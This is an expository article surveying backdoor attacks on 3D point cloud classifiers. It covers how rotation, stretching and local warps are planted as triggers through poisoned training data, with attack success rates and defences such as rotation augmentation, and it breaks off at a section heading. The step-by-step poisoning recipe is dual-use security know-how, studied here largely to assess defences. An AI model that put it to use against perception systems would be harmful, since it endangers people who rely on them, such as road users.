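# Rotation, scaling and local deformation as backdoor triggers in 3D point clouds

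## Point clouds, backdoor training and common preprocessing

A backdoor attack uses a machine-learning model's training data to teach it a hidden rule. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph. In 2021, two groups extended the attacks to 3D point clouds, the format in which laser scanners (LiDAR) and radar record surrounding shapes.

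Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, inserted a small cluster of extra points near the object. In their motivating example, a self-driving car's classifier labels a pedestrian carrying a ball as a car. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PointBA*, tested both a ball of added points and a trigger that adds no points but rotates the whole object by a few degrees. Later attacks also transformed the existing shape, extending the idea from rotations to stretches, shears and smooth local warps.

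### From coordinates to a label

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surfaces of an object or scene. A cloud of n points can be stored as a table with n rows and three columns (x, y and z), but the row order is arbitrary, so n! different tables represent the same cloud. Points can also carry extra channels, such as colour or the strength of the laser's reflection. Classification experiments usually drop these channels and keep only the coordinates of 1,024 points per object.

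An ordinary neural network expects its inputs in a fixed order. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got round this with a simple design. One small network, the same for every point, turns each point's three coordinates into 1,024 features. The model then keeps, for each feature, only the largest value found at any point. If three points score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on some feature, the pooled value is 0.9 whichever point comes first. A few further layers turn the pooled features into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label. In symbols,

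$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) \approx g(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)),$$

where h is the shared per-point network and g is a function, built on the maximum, that ignores order.

PointNet handles each point separately until the pooling step. DGCNN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, also uses each point's neighbours. For every point $x_i$, it finds the 20 nearest points $x_j$, computes a feature from each pair, and keeps the largest value over the neighbours. It does this four times, each time using the previous layer's features to find new neighbours, so later layers can link parts of an object that lie far apart. Pooling over all points and a few final layers then produce the class scores, much as in PointNet.

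The pair feature in DGCNN takes the offset $x_j - x_i$ and the position $x_i$ as inputs. Translating the whole object changes the position but not the offset, so Wang and colleagues could have made the feature invariant to translation by dropping the position. They kept it because the model would otherwise receive only a set of small patches, with no record of where each one sits or which way it faces. This choice is sensible for accuracy, but geometric triggers exploit it. Both networks take raw coordinates as input. Rotating or stretching an object changes nearly all of those coordinates in a consistent way, and max pooling does not undo the change.

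PointNet includes a small alignment network meant to correct for rotation, which predicts a 3×3 matrix and multiplies the input by it. Together with a second alignment step on the features, it raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 87.1% to 89.2%. But the alignment network is trained on the same data as the rest of the model. If a slight rotation predicts the label in that data, training doesn't push the network to remove the rotation.

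Image triggers do not carry over directly, since a point cloud has no pixels to overwrite. Xiang and colleagues considered dropping or moving points but decided against both because such changes depend on the points of each object, which makes it hard to give every sample a common pattern. The orientation trigger of Li and colleagues, PointPBA-O, avoids this problem by applying the same small rotation to every object. The samples share the operation, even though no two objects end up with the same points. The rotation can also pass for natural variation, since real sensors capture objects in all sorts of poses. Li and colleagues give the example of a car tilted slightly upwards that the model classifies as a plant.

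### How the attacker poisons the data

The basic attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a target class, say "table", and a trigger, say a 10° turn about the vertical axis.
2. The attacker takes M samples of other classes, applies the trigger to each, and changes their labels to "table".
3. These samples enter the training set, which then holds N samples in all.
4. The victim trains on everything in the usual way. Most samples teach the ordinary task, while the M altered ones teach that the turn means "table". A model can fit both lessons at once as long as it can tell turned objects from unturned ones.
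5. After deployment, the attacker applies the same turn to a new object and the model answers "table".

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, write the victim's side of this as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(X,y)} L\big(f_\theta(P(X)),\, y\big),$$

where the sum runs over clean and poisoned samples together, L is the training loss, and P stands for whatever preprocessing the victim applies first. The attacker has no say over f, L or P. Xiang and colleagues describe the same position in terms of a data donor. Someone assembling a large training set collects from many sources, and one of the sources is hostile. That donor can gather similar data and contribute it, but does not see the other donors' clean samples and does not know the model's architecture or the training settings. The threat is therefore a fairly modest one in terms of access,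 though the attacker still needs some way of altering the object, or its scan, at test time.

A fixed rotation requires even less of the attacker than the point cluster used by Xiang and colleagues, because the attacker needs no model. Xiang and colleagues had to train a substitute classifier to find a good place for the added points.

Xiang and colleagues poison samples from a single source class, whereas Li and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use samples from every class except the target. Li and colleagues also built a "clean-label" attack for victims who check labels. It alters only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This attack uses rotation only to make the object's own features harder to learn, so that the model relies on an added ball instead. Its success rate falls to around 50%. Nearly all of this work ties one trigger to one target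 class, as *STONE* (2025) points out in proposing an attack with several targets.

### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate, M/N, is the share of training samples that the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 shapes and the attacker alters 50 of them, so the poisoning rate is 5%. The test set holds 200 shapes, of which 20 are tables. Without the trigger, the model classifies 180 of the 200 correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker then applies the trigger to the 180 shapes that are not tables, and the model classifies 171 of them as tables, so the ASR is 95%.

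Papers use different denominators for the ASR. Gao and colleagues count only samples from outside the target class, as in the example above, while Li and colleagues' formula averages over every test sample, including real tables. The choice hardly matters when an attack works, but it matters a good deal when a defence does. If the backdoor in the example vanished completely and the model still recognised 18 of the 20 real tables, the ASR would be 0% under Gao and colleagues' definition and 9% under Li and colleagues'. An ASR near 10% can therefore mean a weak backdoor or none, depending on the denominator.

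Clean accuracy should be compared with that of a model trained on clean data. Gao and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet40, a set of 40 object classes, and got 89.1% with clean data and 86.8% after poisoning a tenth of it with the orientation trigger. In another of their comparisons, which used the PointCNN network and ball triggers, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the clean one (91.7% against 91.1%), so I would not read much into gaps of about a point. A victim who has only the poisoned data has no clean model to compare with.

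### The benchmark shapes

Four datasets recur in this literature. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. An attacker alters about 490 of the training shapes at the 5% poisoning rate used by Li and colleagues, and about 980 at the 10% rate used by Gao and colleagues. ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset. ShapeNetPart has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories. It was designed to test whether models can label the parts of an object, but the attack papers use it for classifying whole objects.

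These three datasets consist of computer-made shapes that are complete and free of noise, and the shapes within a category generally share one orientation. Li and colleagues say they rely on this shared orientation. 3D datasets usually come either aligned or with orientation labels, so a specific departure from the common pose can work as a signal. If the chairs in a training set already faced in all directions, a chair turned by 10° would not stand out.

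ScanObjectNN holds 2,902 objects in 15 categories, which *Let Images Give You More* (2022) traces to two collections of real indoor scans. *NIMBA* (2024) gives around 15,000 objects, a figure that presumably includes altered copies. According to *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019), such scans differ from CAD models in having background clutter, holes, hidden surfaces and uneven point density. In the hardest version of the dataset, the box around each object is also shifted, rotated about the vertical axis and rescaled. PointNet scores 89.2% on ModelNet40 but 68.2% on that version, according to *Adaptive Channel Encoding for Point Cloud Analysis* (2021).

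### What normalisation removes

Before training, the victim samples a fixed number of points from each shape and normalises them by moving and resizing the cloud to fit a standard space. Qi et al., Wang et al. and Gao et al. use a ball of radius 1, while Li et al. use the cube $[0,1]^3$. Normalisation undoes any shift or uniform scaling of the whole cloud, so neither can serve as a trigger.

Take the ball. Let c be the average of the points and m the largest distance from c to any point. A common way to normalise is

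$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - c}{m}.$$

Now suppose an attacker enlarges the object by a factor s and shifts it by t, so that each point becomes $s x_i + t$. The average becomes $sc + t$ and the largest distance becomes $sm$. The normalised point is then

$$\frac{(s x_i + t) - (s c + t)}{s m} = \frac{x_i - c}{m},$$

exactly as before. Translation and uniform scaling leave no trace, provided that normalisation runs after the attacker's change.

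A rotation survives normalisation because it turns the average along with the points and preserves all distances, so the normalised cloud is rotated by the same angle. Anisotropic scaling, which stretches a shape by different factors along different axes, survives too. For example, if a table top is twice as long as it is wide and the attacker stretches only the length by 10%, the ratio of length to width becomes 2.2. Uniform resizing can't restore the original ratio because it scales both dimensions equally.

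The effect of scaling to a cube depends on how the axes are divided. Dividing all three by the longest side of the object's bounding box cancels the same two changes as scaling to a ball. Dividing each axis by its own side would also cancel a stretch along the axes, but would discard the object's proportions, which a classifier presumably needs.

Victims often apply random changes during training, known as augmentation, to make the model less sensitive to them. Standard recipes differ on rotation, the change that matters most here. Qi and colleagues rotate each training shape by a random angle about the vertical axis and jitter its points, while Wang and colleagues list random scaling and small displacements but no rotation. Some victims also run statistical outlier removal (SOR), which deletes points unusually far from their nearest neighbours.

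### One formula for adding and transforming

Li and colleagues wrote both of their triggers as cases of a single function:

$$G(X) = (I - \mathrm{Diag}(d))\,XA + \mathrm{Diag}(d)\,B.$$

Here X is the n×3 table of coordinates, A is a 3×3 matrix, B is a second table of n points, and d is a list of n zeros and ones. Diag(d) is the square matrix with d along its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The formula changes each row $x_i$ of X to $x_i A$ if $d_i = 0$, and replaces it with $b_i$, the matching row of B, if $d_i = 1$.

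Setting A = I gives the ball trigger, which leaves the object in place and replaces a few of its points with points on a foreign object. Li and colleagues cap the share of replaced points at 5%, or 51 out of 1,024. Setting every $d_i$ to zero removes B and leaves G(X) = XA, a trigger that moves every point without replacing any.

The same paper bounds how far a trigger can displace the cloud. Adding up the distances that all the points move gives at most

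$$\sigma(A^\top - I)\,\lVert X\rVert + r\,\lVert d\rVert_1,$$

where σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, ‖X‖ is the sum of the points' distances from the origin, r is the furthest that any swapped point lies from the (transformed) point it replaces, and $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the number of swapped points. For a rotation by an angle ω, σ works out as 2 sin(ω/2), or about 0.17 at 10°. In a ball of radius 1, then, a 10° turn moves no point by more than 0.17, and points near the axis hardly move. The ball trigger has the opposite profile, with a few points moving a long way and the rest staying put.

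Triggers that transform the shape come in three types. A rigid transformation preserves every distance between points, and once normalisation has removed shifts, only a rotation remains. A linear but non-rigid transformation also applies a single matrix A to the whole object, but it stretches or shears the object, so straight edges stay straight while lengths and angles change. A nonlinear transformation moves points by a rule that varies from place to place rather than by a single matrix, and it can bend a straight edge. The weighted local transformation (WLT) of Gao and colleagues, which blends rotations and scalings centred on several anchor points, is nonlinear. The formula of Li and colleagues does not cover it because their A is the same for every point.

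*Information Blackhole* (2026) classifies triggers slightly differently, into inserted points, "rotation-related transformations" and a later group of deformations. Separating rigid triggers from linear but non-rigid ones is useful for a defender because they differ in how many parameters a defence must cover. A rotation has three parameters, while a general 3×3 matrix has nine, or eight once normalisation has removed overall size. A nonlinear warp can have as many as its designer chooses.

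Some triggers leave every point's coordinates unchanged. The trigger in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead shifts an extra channel, such as reflection intensity, by a constant amount. This attack works only on models that take that channel as input, and the classifiers in the standard benchmark experiments take only coordinates.

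## A fixed rotation as trigger, and what rotation augmentation does to it

In their main tests of the orientation trigger, Li and colleagues rotated objects by 10° about the vertical axis and poisoned 5% of the training samples. The trigger worked on every model and dataset they tried. Later groups found that rotation augmentation, a common training step that rotates each sample by a random angle, removes the backdoor almost completely. The random rotations must be about the same axis as the trigger, and their range must include its angle.

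### How far a small turn moves the points

Take z as the vertical axis. A turn about it leaves every height unchanged and moves each point along a horizontal circle. Suppose a point lies at distance r from the axis, and draw the x-axis through it, so that it starts at (r, 0). After a turn by the angle ω it sits at (r cos ω, r sin ω). The straight-line distance between the two positions is

$$\sqrt{(r\cos\omega - r)^2 + (r\sin\omega)^2} = r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\omega} = 2r\sin(\omega/2).$$

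For 10° this comes to 0.174r, hence the maximum of about 0.17 in a ball of radius 1.

The same factor is the σ in Li and colleagues' bound on total displacement, because $A^\top - I$ multiplies the length of any horizontal vector by 2 sin(ω/2) and sends any vertical vector to zero. A rotation swaps no points, so the bound reduces to

$$\sum_j \lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert \le 2\sin(\omega/2)\sum_j \lVert x_j \rVert,$$

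where $\hat{x}_j$ is the point after the turn. The right-hand side uses each point's distance from the origin, whereas the true displacement depends on its distance from the axis. The two sides are equal only if all the points lie in the horizontal plane through the origin. For a tall floor lamp, most of whose points lie close to the axis, the real displacement is far below the bound.

All this assumes that the rotation axis runs through the middle of the object, as it does when the object is fitted into a ball centred on the origin. Li and colleagues instead fit their objects into the cube $[0,1]^3$, which has the origin at a corner. If they rotated the objects after that step, the axis would pass through that corner, and a 10° rotation would move the centre of the cube by about 0.12. The trigger would then be a rotation plus a small translation, unless the training script normalised the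 data again.

### Success by model, target class and angle

Li and colleagues attacked four networks: PointNet, DGCNN, PointCNN (which applies a form of convolution to neighbouring points) and PointNet++ (a successor to PointNet that repeats its pooling over small neighbourhoods). *Appendix of “PointBA”* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also gives the same networks' accuracy after training on clean data. The table shows this figure in brackets beside the backdoored model's clean accuracy. All values are percentages.

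| Network | ModelNet10: ASR | Clean accuracy | ModelNet40: ASR | Clean accuracy | ShapeNetPart: ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95.5 | 90.3 (89.7) | 93.2 | 85.9 (85.1) | 99.6 | 98.8 (98.1) |
| PointNet++ | 95.2 | 91.6 (92.1) | 94.7 | 89.8 (89.4) | 94.5 | 98.4 (98.5) |
| DGCNN | 94.8 | 92.8 (92.6) | 97.5 | 89.1 (90.1) | 99.9 | 97.7 (98.9) |
| PointCNN | 95.8 | 91.5 (92.2) | 93.1 | 88.7 (88.8) | 100 | 98.7 (98.3) |

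In six of the twelve cases, the backdoored model was slightly more accurate on clean shapes than the clean model, and it was never more than 1.2 points less accurate. A victim who checked only test accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack. Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on the same networks and datasets at a poisoning rate of 10% and got ASRs between 91.4% and 98.3%.

The choice of target class made little difference. Li and colleagues used each of the ten ModelNet10 categories as the target for PointNet++, and the ASR ranged from 95.8% for chairs to 98.8% for tables. Bathtubs, which make up only 2.7% of the dataset, reached 98.4%. "Table" was also the target in the main test, where the ASR on the same network was 95.2%. The setup looks identical, so the 3.6-point gap between the two table results gives some idea of how much these figures vary from run to run. The poisoning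 rate also mattered little. The ASR stayed above 90% except when the attacker altered 3% of the data or less, where it was slightly lower.

The angle matters only when it is very small. The second column of the next table gives the result of the formula above for a point at distance 1 from the axis. The other figures are from Li and colleagues.

| Trigger angle | Largest displacement | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
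|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25° | 0.02 | 27.9 | 92.6 |
| 2.5° | 0.04 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| 5° | 0.09 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

Most of the rise comes between 1.25° and 2.5°, and the curve is flat above 5°. When 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, neighbours lie roughly 0.11 apart, so a turn of 2.5° moves no point even halfway to its neighbour. Such a turn still works as a trigger nearly nine times out of ten. A single point could hardly reveal it, because random sampling of the surface scatters the points more widely than that. But the turn moves all the points in a consistent pattern, and the network uses all of them. At 1.25° the pattern is presumably too faint for the network to detect reliably.

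Tilting the object about either horizontal axis works at least as well as rotating it about the vertical axis. With PointNet++ and a 10° tilt, Li and colleagues got between 97.4% and 99.6% across the three datasets, against 94.5% to 95.2% for the vertical axis. They treat this small difference as insignificant, but it favours the tilt on all three datasets.

### Aligned data and symmetric shapes

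The trigger depends on the benchmark shapes sharing an orientation, and even a moderate spread in orientation would hide most of the poisoned samples among clean ones. If clean chairs face anywhere from 30° left to 30° right, the poisoned chairs, each turned a further 10° to the right, range from 20° left to 40° right. Five-sixths of that range also contains clean chairs with correct labels, so the model cannot use the angle to distinguish most poisoned chairs from clean ones.

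Alignment doesn't help the attacker when a shape looks the same from every side. If the attacker turns a plain round bowl about its own axis, each point moves along the surface, but the surface stays in place. Because the points are a random sample of that surface, the turned cloud is just another sample of the same bowl. In training, a poisoned bowl labelled "toilet" is therefore a mislabelled bowl, and at test time turning a bowl can't set off the backdoor. A square stool looks the same after a quarter turn, but a turn of 10° is visible.

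ModelNet40 includes bottles, bowls, cones and vases, many of them nearly round. A tilt changes such shapes more than a turn about the vertical axis does, which may partly explain why tilts did slightly better. It can't be the whole reason, because ModelNet10 consists mostly of furniture and fittings with a clear front, and the gap was just as wide there. Reporting the ASR for each class of triggered object would help settle this.

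### The angle-range experiment

Gao and colleagues suspected that rotation augmentation defeats the trigger by producing clean samples that look like poisoned ones, and they tested this in a brief experiment. The trigger was a 10° rotation, and the victim rotated training samples by a random angle. The ASR was 97.5% when that angle was drawn from 0–10°, 11.7% for 0–20° and 3.4% for 0–360°.

In Gao and colleagues' description of training, the victim applies the same preprocessing to every sample, clean or poisoned, so a poisoned sample reaches the model at 10° plus a random angle. This is also the only realistic arrangement, since a victim who could tell the poisoned samples apart would delete them. If the poisoned samples stayed at exactly 10° while the clean ones were rotated randomly, the model might still learn to recognise that single angle.

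Gao and colleagues observe that wide augmentation "covers" the trigger but do not calculate the overlap. If the random angle is uniform between 0° and R, clean samples lie between 0° and R, and the 10° trigger puts poisoned samples between 10° and R + 10°. For R between 10° and 360°, roughly 1 − 10/R of the poisoned samples are then at angles that clean samples also reach.

| Random angle | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Poisoned samples that overlap | ASR (%) |
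|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 0–10° | 10–20° | none | 97.5 |
| 0–20° | 0–20° | 10–30° | half | 11.7 |
| 0–360° | whole circle | whole circle | all | 3.4 |

The formula needs a correction for the full circle, because angles past 360° wrap round to 0°. Adding 10° to a uniformly random angle gives another uniformly random angle, so the trigger does not change the distribution of angles.

Inside the overlap, the model predicts the true label because it is far more common. In ModelNet10, tables are 9.8% of the shapes, so about 902 of every 1,000 training samples belong to other classes. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attacker relabels 100 of those as tables and leaves 802 unchanged. Both groups are spread evenly over ranges of angles of the same width, so at any angle in the overlap, such as 15°, there are about eight correctly labelled samples for every poisoned one.

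The usual training loss charges the model −log p for a sample, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. If a fraction q of otherwise identical samples carry the label "table", the average loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

with p now the probability given to "table". This is smallest at p = q. Here q is 100/902, or about 11%, so the best the model can do is to give "table" 11% and "chair" 89%. The highest score decides the answer, and the answer is "chair". For "table" to win inside the overlap, the attacker would have to relabel more than half of all the shapes from other classes, which is some 45% of the training set. At the 5% rate that Li and colleagues used, the odds against the attacker are about 17 to 1.

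This reasoning assumes the network can only count. A real network can also memorise individual samples, although random rotation makes that harder because each sample appears at a new angle every time.

The calculation also fits the measured rates only roughly. Gao and colleagues do not say whether they also applied the random rotation to the triggered test inputs. If they didn't, each test object was rotated by exactly 10°. With augmentation of 0–20°, that is in the middle of the clean range, so the ASR should be low, as observed. With 0–10°, it is on the border between the clean and the poisoned ranges, where a mixed result seems more likely than the measured 97.5%.

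If they did rotate the test inputs, the first figure makes sense, since all of them would fall in the purely poisoned range of 10–20°. But then the second figure should be near 50%, because half of the test objects would fall between 20° and 30°, where every training sample carries the target label. Neither reading explains both numbers. The experiment is good evidence that wide augmentation defeats the trigger, but not of how wide it has to be. Gao and colleagues claim only that it verifies their explanation "to some extent".

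A later replication casts further doubt on the narrow-range result. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) reports an ASR of 7.66% for the orientation trigger under random rotation about the vertical axis "with a maximum angle of 10°". If that means up to 10° in either direction, clean samples span −10° to 10° and poisoned ones 0° to 20°. Half of each range overlaps the other, as in the 0–20° case, and the ASR is consistent with the 11.7% reported there. If it means 0° to 10°, the ASR contradicts the 97.5%.

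A narrow augmentation range is a poor choice for the defender however the conflict is resolved, because the attacker can pick a larger trigger angle. Only rotation over the full circle covers every angle. Li and colleagues found that a 40° trigger works as well as a 10° one on a model trained without augmentation. If the victim augments with rotations of up to 20°, clean samples would lie at 0–20° and samples with a 40° trigger at 40–60°, so the two ranges would not overlap. The attack should then survive, though the rotation would be much more conspicuous.

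### Larger tests of augmentation

Gao and colleagues' main comparison combined random rotations of under 20° about the vertical axis with statistical outlier removal (SOR). The orientation trigger's attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 4.2% and 14.8% across four networks and three datasets.

They then added preprocessing steps one at a time for PointNet++ on ModelNet10, which shows that the vertical rotation, rather than SOR, lowered the ASR. The ASR was 98.3% with no preprocessing, 98.6% with SOR alone, and 8.4% once they added the vertical rotation. It then varied between 6.5% and 13.7%, with no clear trend, as they added full-circle rotations about all three axes, random scaling, shifts, dropping of points and jitter.

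The one exception was DUP-Net, a defence that removes outliers and then fills in new points with a neural network, which doubled each cloud from 1,024 to 2,048 points. When Gao and colleagues combined DUP-Net with SOR and the same rotation of up to 20°, the ASR was 39.5%, compared with 10.0% when they used random sampling of points instead of DUP-Net. At this range, half of the poisoned samples lie beyond 20° and keep a usable signal. Denser clouds may make that signal easier to learn, but this is a guess based on a single result.

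*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) repeated the test with DGCNN on ModelNet40 and applied each kind of augmentation separately. Its orientation trigger was again a 10° rotation about the vertical axis.

| Augmentation during training | ASR of the orientation trigger (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.83 |
| Rotation | 2.66 |
| Jitter | 93.33 |
| Scaling | 93.00 |
| Shifting | 92.67 |
| All four | 2.17 |

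With 40 classes, a model without a backdoor would give any one label to about 2.5% of inputs on average, so the figures of 2.66% and 2.17% mean that rotation removed essentially all of the backdoor's effect. The other steps left the trigger intact because jitter moves each point at random without changing the object's overall direction, and uniform scaling and shifting don't change angles. Li and colleagues had found much the same with PointNet++, where jitter lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 94.4% and scaling lowered it to 93.7%.

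The starting point of 89.83% is lower than the earlier results for the same network and dataset, which were 97.5% (Li and colleagues) and 95.9% (Gao and colleagues). The target classes and some settings differ, but the effect of augmentation is more than ten times as large as either gap.

By 2024, papers on new attacks treated this weakness as settled. *iBA* (2024), which uses a neural network to generate its trigger, calls rotation augmentation a common practice that can "easily nullify" attacks based on rotation. The threat depends on how common the practice is. A victim who followed the original PointNet recipe, which applies random rotations about the vertical axis, would have been largely safe from the main version of this trigger even without knowing it existed, while one who followed the DGCNN recipe would have been exposed.

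### Augmentation about a different axis

Li and colleagues tested augmentation and concluded that their attack withstood it. On PointNet++ and ModelNet10, random rotations of under 30° reduced the ASR only from 95.2% to 89.8%. But the trigger rotated objects about the z-axis, while the augmentation rotated them about the y-axis. Li and colleagues add that augmentation does resist the attack when the two axes are parallel, which they call self-evident and give no figure for.

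The geometry bears them out. Suppose the attacker turns a chair by 10° about z, and the victim then turns it by some angle about y. To hide the trigger, the victim would need some other chair, unpoisoned and turned only about y, to end up in the same position. That can't happen. A turn about y leaves the y-direction of the object where it was, whereas the trigger has already tipped that direction by 10°, and no further turn about y will bring it back. In figures, if the two random turns about y differ by φ, the angle θ between the poisoned chair and the clean one satisfies

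$$\cos(\theta/2) = |\cos(\varphi/2)|\cos 5^\circ \le \cos 5^\circ,$$

so θ is never less than 10°. The random turns spread the samples out, which makes the trigger somewhat harder to learn, but clean and poisoned samples never coincide.

Li and colleagues describe rotation about the y-axis as the typical implementation of rotation augmentation, citing PointNet++ and PointCNN. In many 3D files, however, y is the vertical axis, and the usual augmentation rotates objects about the vertical axis, whichever letter it has. In data where z is vertical, a victim who followed that practice would rotate objects about the same axis as the trigger. The 89.8% therefore measures resistance to augmentation about a different axis and doesn't show how well the vertical trigger would withstand the usual augmentation.

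Augmenting the training data with rotations only about the vertical axis helps the attacker, because it leaves tilts uncovered. Li and colleagues' 10° tilts had an ASR of 97% or more without augmentation, and the geometry implies that vertical augmentation will not hide them. A defence against rotation triggers in general has to rotate the training shapes about all three axes.

### The cost in clean accuracy

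Models trained with rotation augmentation in these experiments tend to lose some clean accuracy. SOR and rotation together lowered the clean accuracy of models poisoned with the orientation trigger by an average of 2.5 points across Gao and colleagues' twelve combinations of network and dataset. The largest fall was 7.4 points, for PointNet++ on ModelNet40 (from 89.9% to 82.5%).

Much of this loss probably comes from the poisoned samples. They remain in the training set with the wrong labels, and once augmentation hides the trigger, the model can no longer distinguish them by their angle, so a tenth of the training data becomes ordinary label noise. If this is right, the same preprocessing should cause a smaller loss when it fails to hide the trigger, because the model can still tell the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

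Gao and colleagues ran the same tests on their own trigger, a local warp that largely survives this preprocessing. The average loss was 1.2 points, about half that with the orientation trigger. They also report results for PointNet++ on ModelNet10 using SOR without rotation. Adding rotation increased the loss by 2.5 points with the orientation trigger and 0.5 with the warp. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* shows the same pattern. Under its rotation augmentation, the model poisoned with the orientation trigger had a clean accuracy of 86.8%, while models poisoned with four other attacks, all of which survived the rotation, had between 89.3% and 90.6%.

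For the cost of rotation itself, the better evidence comes from Li and colleagues' clean-label attack, which has a ball as its trigger and leaves every training label correct. Without augmentation, PointNet++ had a clean accuracy of 91.6% on ModelNet10 and 98.0% on ShapeNetPart. With random rotation of up to 5°, 10° and 30°, it was 92.1%, 93.2% and 92.3% on the first dataset, and 97.8%, 97.5% and 97.0% on the second. So moderate rotation costs a point at most. (It hardly touched the attack either. On ModelNet10 the ASR went from 53.8% to 48.2% at 30°, because turning an object does nothing to remove a ball.)

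Full-circle rotation about all three axes is a harsher augmentation, and its effect on clean accuracy is less clear. When Gao and colleagues added it to SOR and vertical rotation, clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.5% for the orientation trigger and from 92.4% to 89.9% for the warp. Adding random scaling next raised these figures to 90.6% and 91.2%. There is no obvious reason why scaling should help that much, so differences of two or three points in this series may be largely chance. None of these experiments compares models trained on entirely clean data with and without three-axis rotation, a comparison a defender would want before adopting it.

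### Invariant networks, alignment and filtering

Augmentation only encourages a model to ignore orientation. Some networks ignore it by construction. *A Closer Look at Rotation Invariant Deep Point Cloud Analysis* (2021) describes designs that replace raw coordinates with quantities such as the distances and angles between points. A rotation changes none of these, so the network gives exactly the same output for an object and for a turned copy of it:

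$$f(XA) = f(X) \quad \text{for every rotation } A.$$

No rotation can act as a trigger for such a network. It classifies a rotated chair the same way as the same chair unrotated, so the ASR can't exceed the rate at which it mistakes ordinary objects for the target class. The poisoned samples would still do harm as mislabelled data, as they do under augmentation.

A network with this guarantee cannot use orientation, which can be informative. The same flat panel may be a door when it stands upright and a table top when it lies flat. The same paper says that one such design, SPH-Net, can express only a restricted range of features because of the way it computes them. It also finds that methods that combine predictions over randomly sampled rotations at test time do not perform entirely stably, because their performance depends on how well the sample covers the possible rotations.

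Another approach is to estimate each object's orientation and rotate it to a standard pose before training and before classification. If this were exact, it would remove a rotation trigger just as an invariant network does. *Symmetry-Robust 3D Orientation Estimation* (2024) presents an estimator trained on all of ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, and shows that it also works on shapes outside that collection. The paper distinguishes methods that only bring a shape upright from those that also find which way it faces. The first kind cannot remove a rotation about the vertical axis, because such a rotation leaves the object upright.

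Even a full estimate would have to be precise. A trigger of 2.5° had an ASR of 86.9%, so the backdoor might still work if an estimator removed most of a 10° turn but left a consistent 2.5°. Random errors of that size would matter less, because they would make clean and poisoned samples harder to tell apart. A shape's true orientation can also be ambiguous, as *Symmetry-Robust 3D Orientation Estimation* points out. This doesn't matter for round shapes, since a turn about the vertical axis doesn't change them. The square stool has four equally good "fronts", but turning it to face any of them would still remove a 10° trigger.

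The estimator must also be built without the poisoned data, whereas PointNet's built-in alignment network is trained on it. There appears to be no published test of invariant networks or a separate alignment step against the orientation trigger. Invariant networks are almost mathematically certain to work against pure rotations, but the case for a separate alignment step depends on an error rate that would have to be measured.

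Defences designed for image triggers do not solve this problem. *Just Rotate it* (2022), which uses rotation as a trigger for image models, reviews existing methods and argues that they cannot stop such attacks because they all assume that the trigger is a patch. A method that searches for a small suspicious region will not find one when the whole object is rotated.

Li and colleagues tried one defence that assumes nothing about the trigger's form. They trained a small classifier on a clean fifth of ModelNet10, using standard numerical descriptions of shape, and discarded training samples whose labels it rated implausible. A rotated chair labelled "table" is still recognisable as a chair, so the classifier can flag it. The filter removed up to 82% of the poisoned samples, but it also discarded legitimate data, up to 24% of the whole dataset. At a 5% poisoning rate, the remaining 18% of poisoned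 samples would be just under 1% of the original training set. It is uncertain whether so few samples can still plant the backdoor, because Li and colleagues say only that the ASR is slightly reduced at low poisoning rates. Filtering also requires a trusted set of clean samples, which rotation augmentation does not.

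## Stretching and shearing the whole shape: the noisy-rotation trigger

A trigger can be nearly as simple as a fixed rotation and still survive rotation augmentation, provided its matrix is not quite a rotation. Fan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Be Careful with Rotation*, proposed a trigger of this kind and called it NRBdoor, short for Noisy Rotation Backdoor. The attacker multiplies every point p of the object by the same matrix,

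$$p' = (I + N)\,p,$$

where I is the identity matrix and N is a 3×3 table of mostly small numbers.

Fan and colleagues wanted one trigger for both point clouds and meshes. A mesh describes a surface by corner points, called vertices, joined into polygons. Many mesh networks require the surface to be closed. Attaching a separate ball as the trigger can violate that requirement, but multiplying the vertices by a matrix keeps all the connections between them.

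They also call the trigger natural. Software that combines 3D scans has to estimate how the sensor or the object moved between scans, usually by matching points. They argue that the matrix used in practice is often not exactly a rotation because of wrong matches and calibration errors.

This argument is weaker for stretches than for turns. One cited method aligns two clouds by singular value decomposition, which in its standard form returns an exact rotation, so a bad match gives a wrong angle but no stretch. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models* (2020) also mentions inaccurate calibration in self-driving cars, but as a source of small rigid movements. Neither error would explain a matrix that makes a car noticeably longer.

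### What each entry of the matrix does

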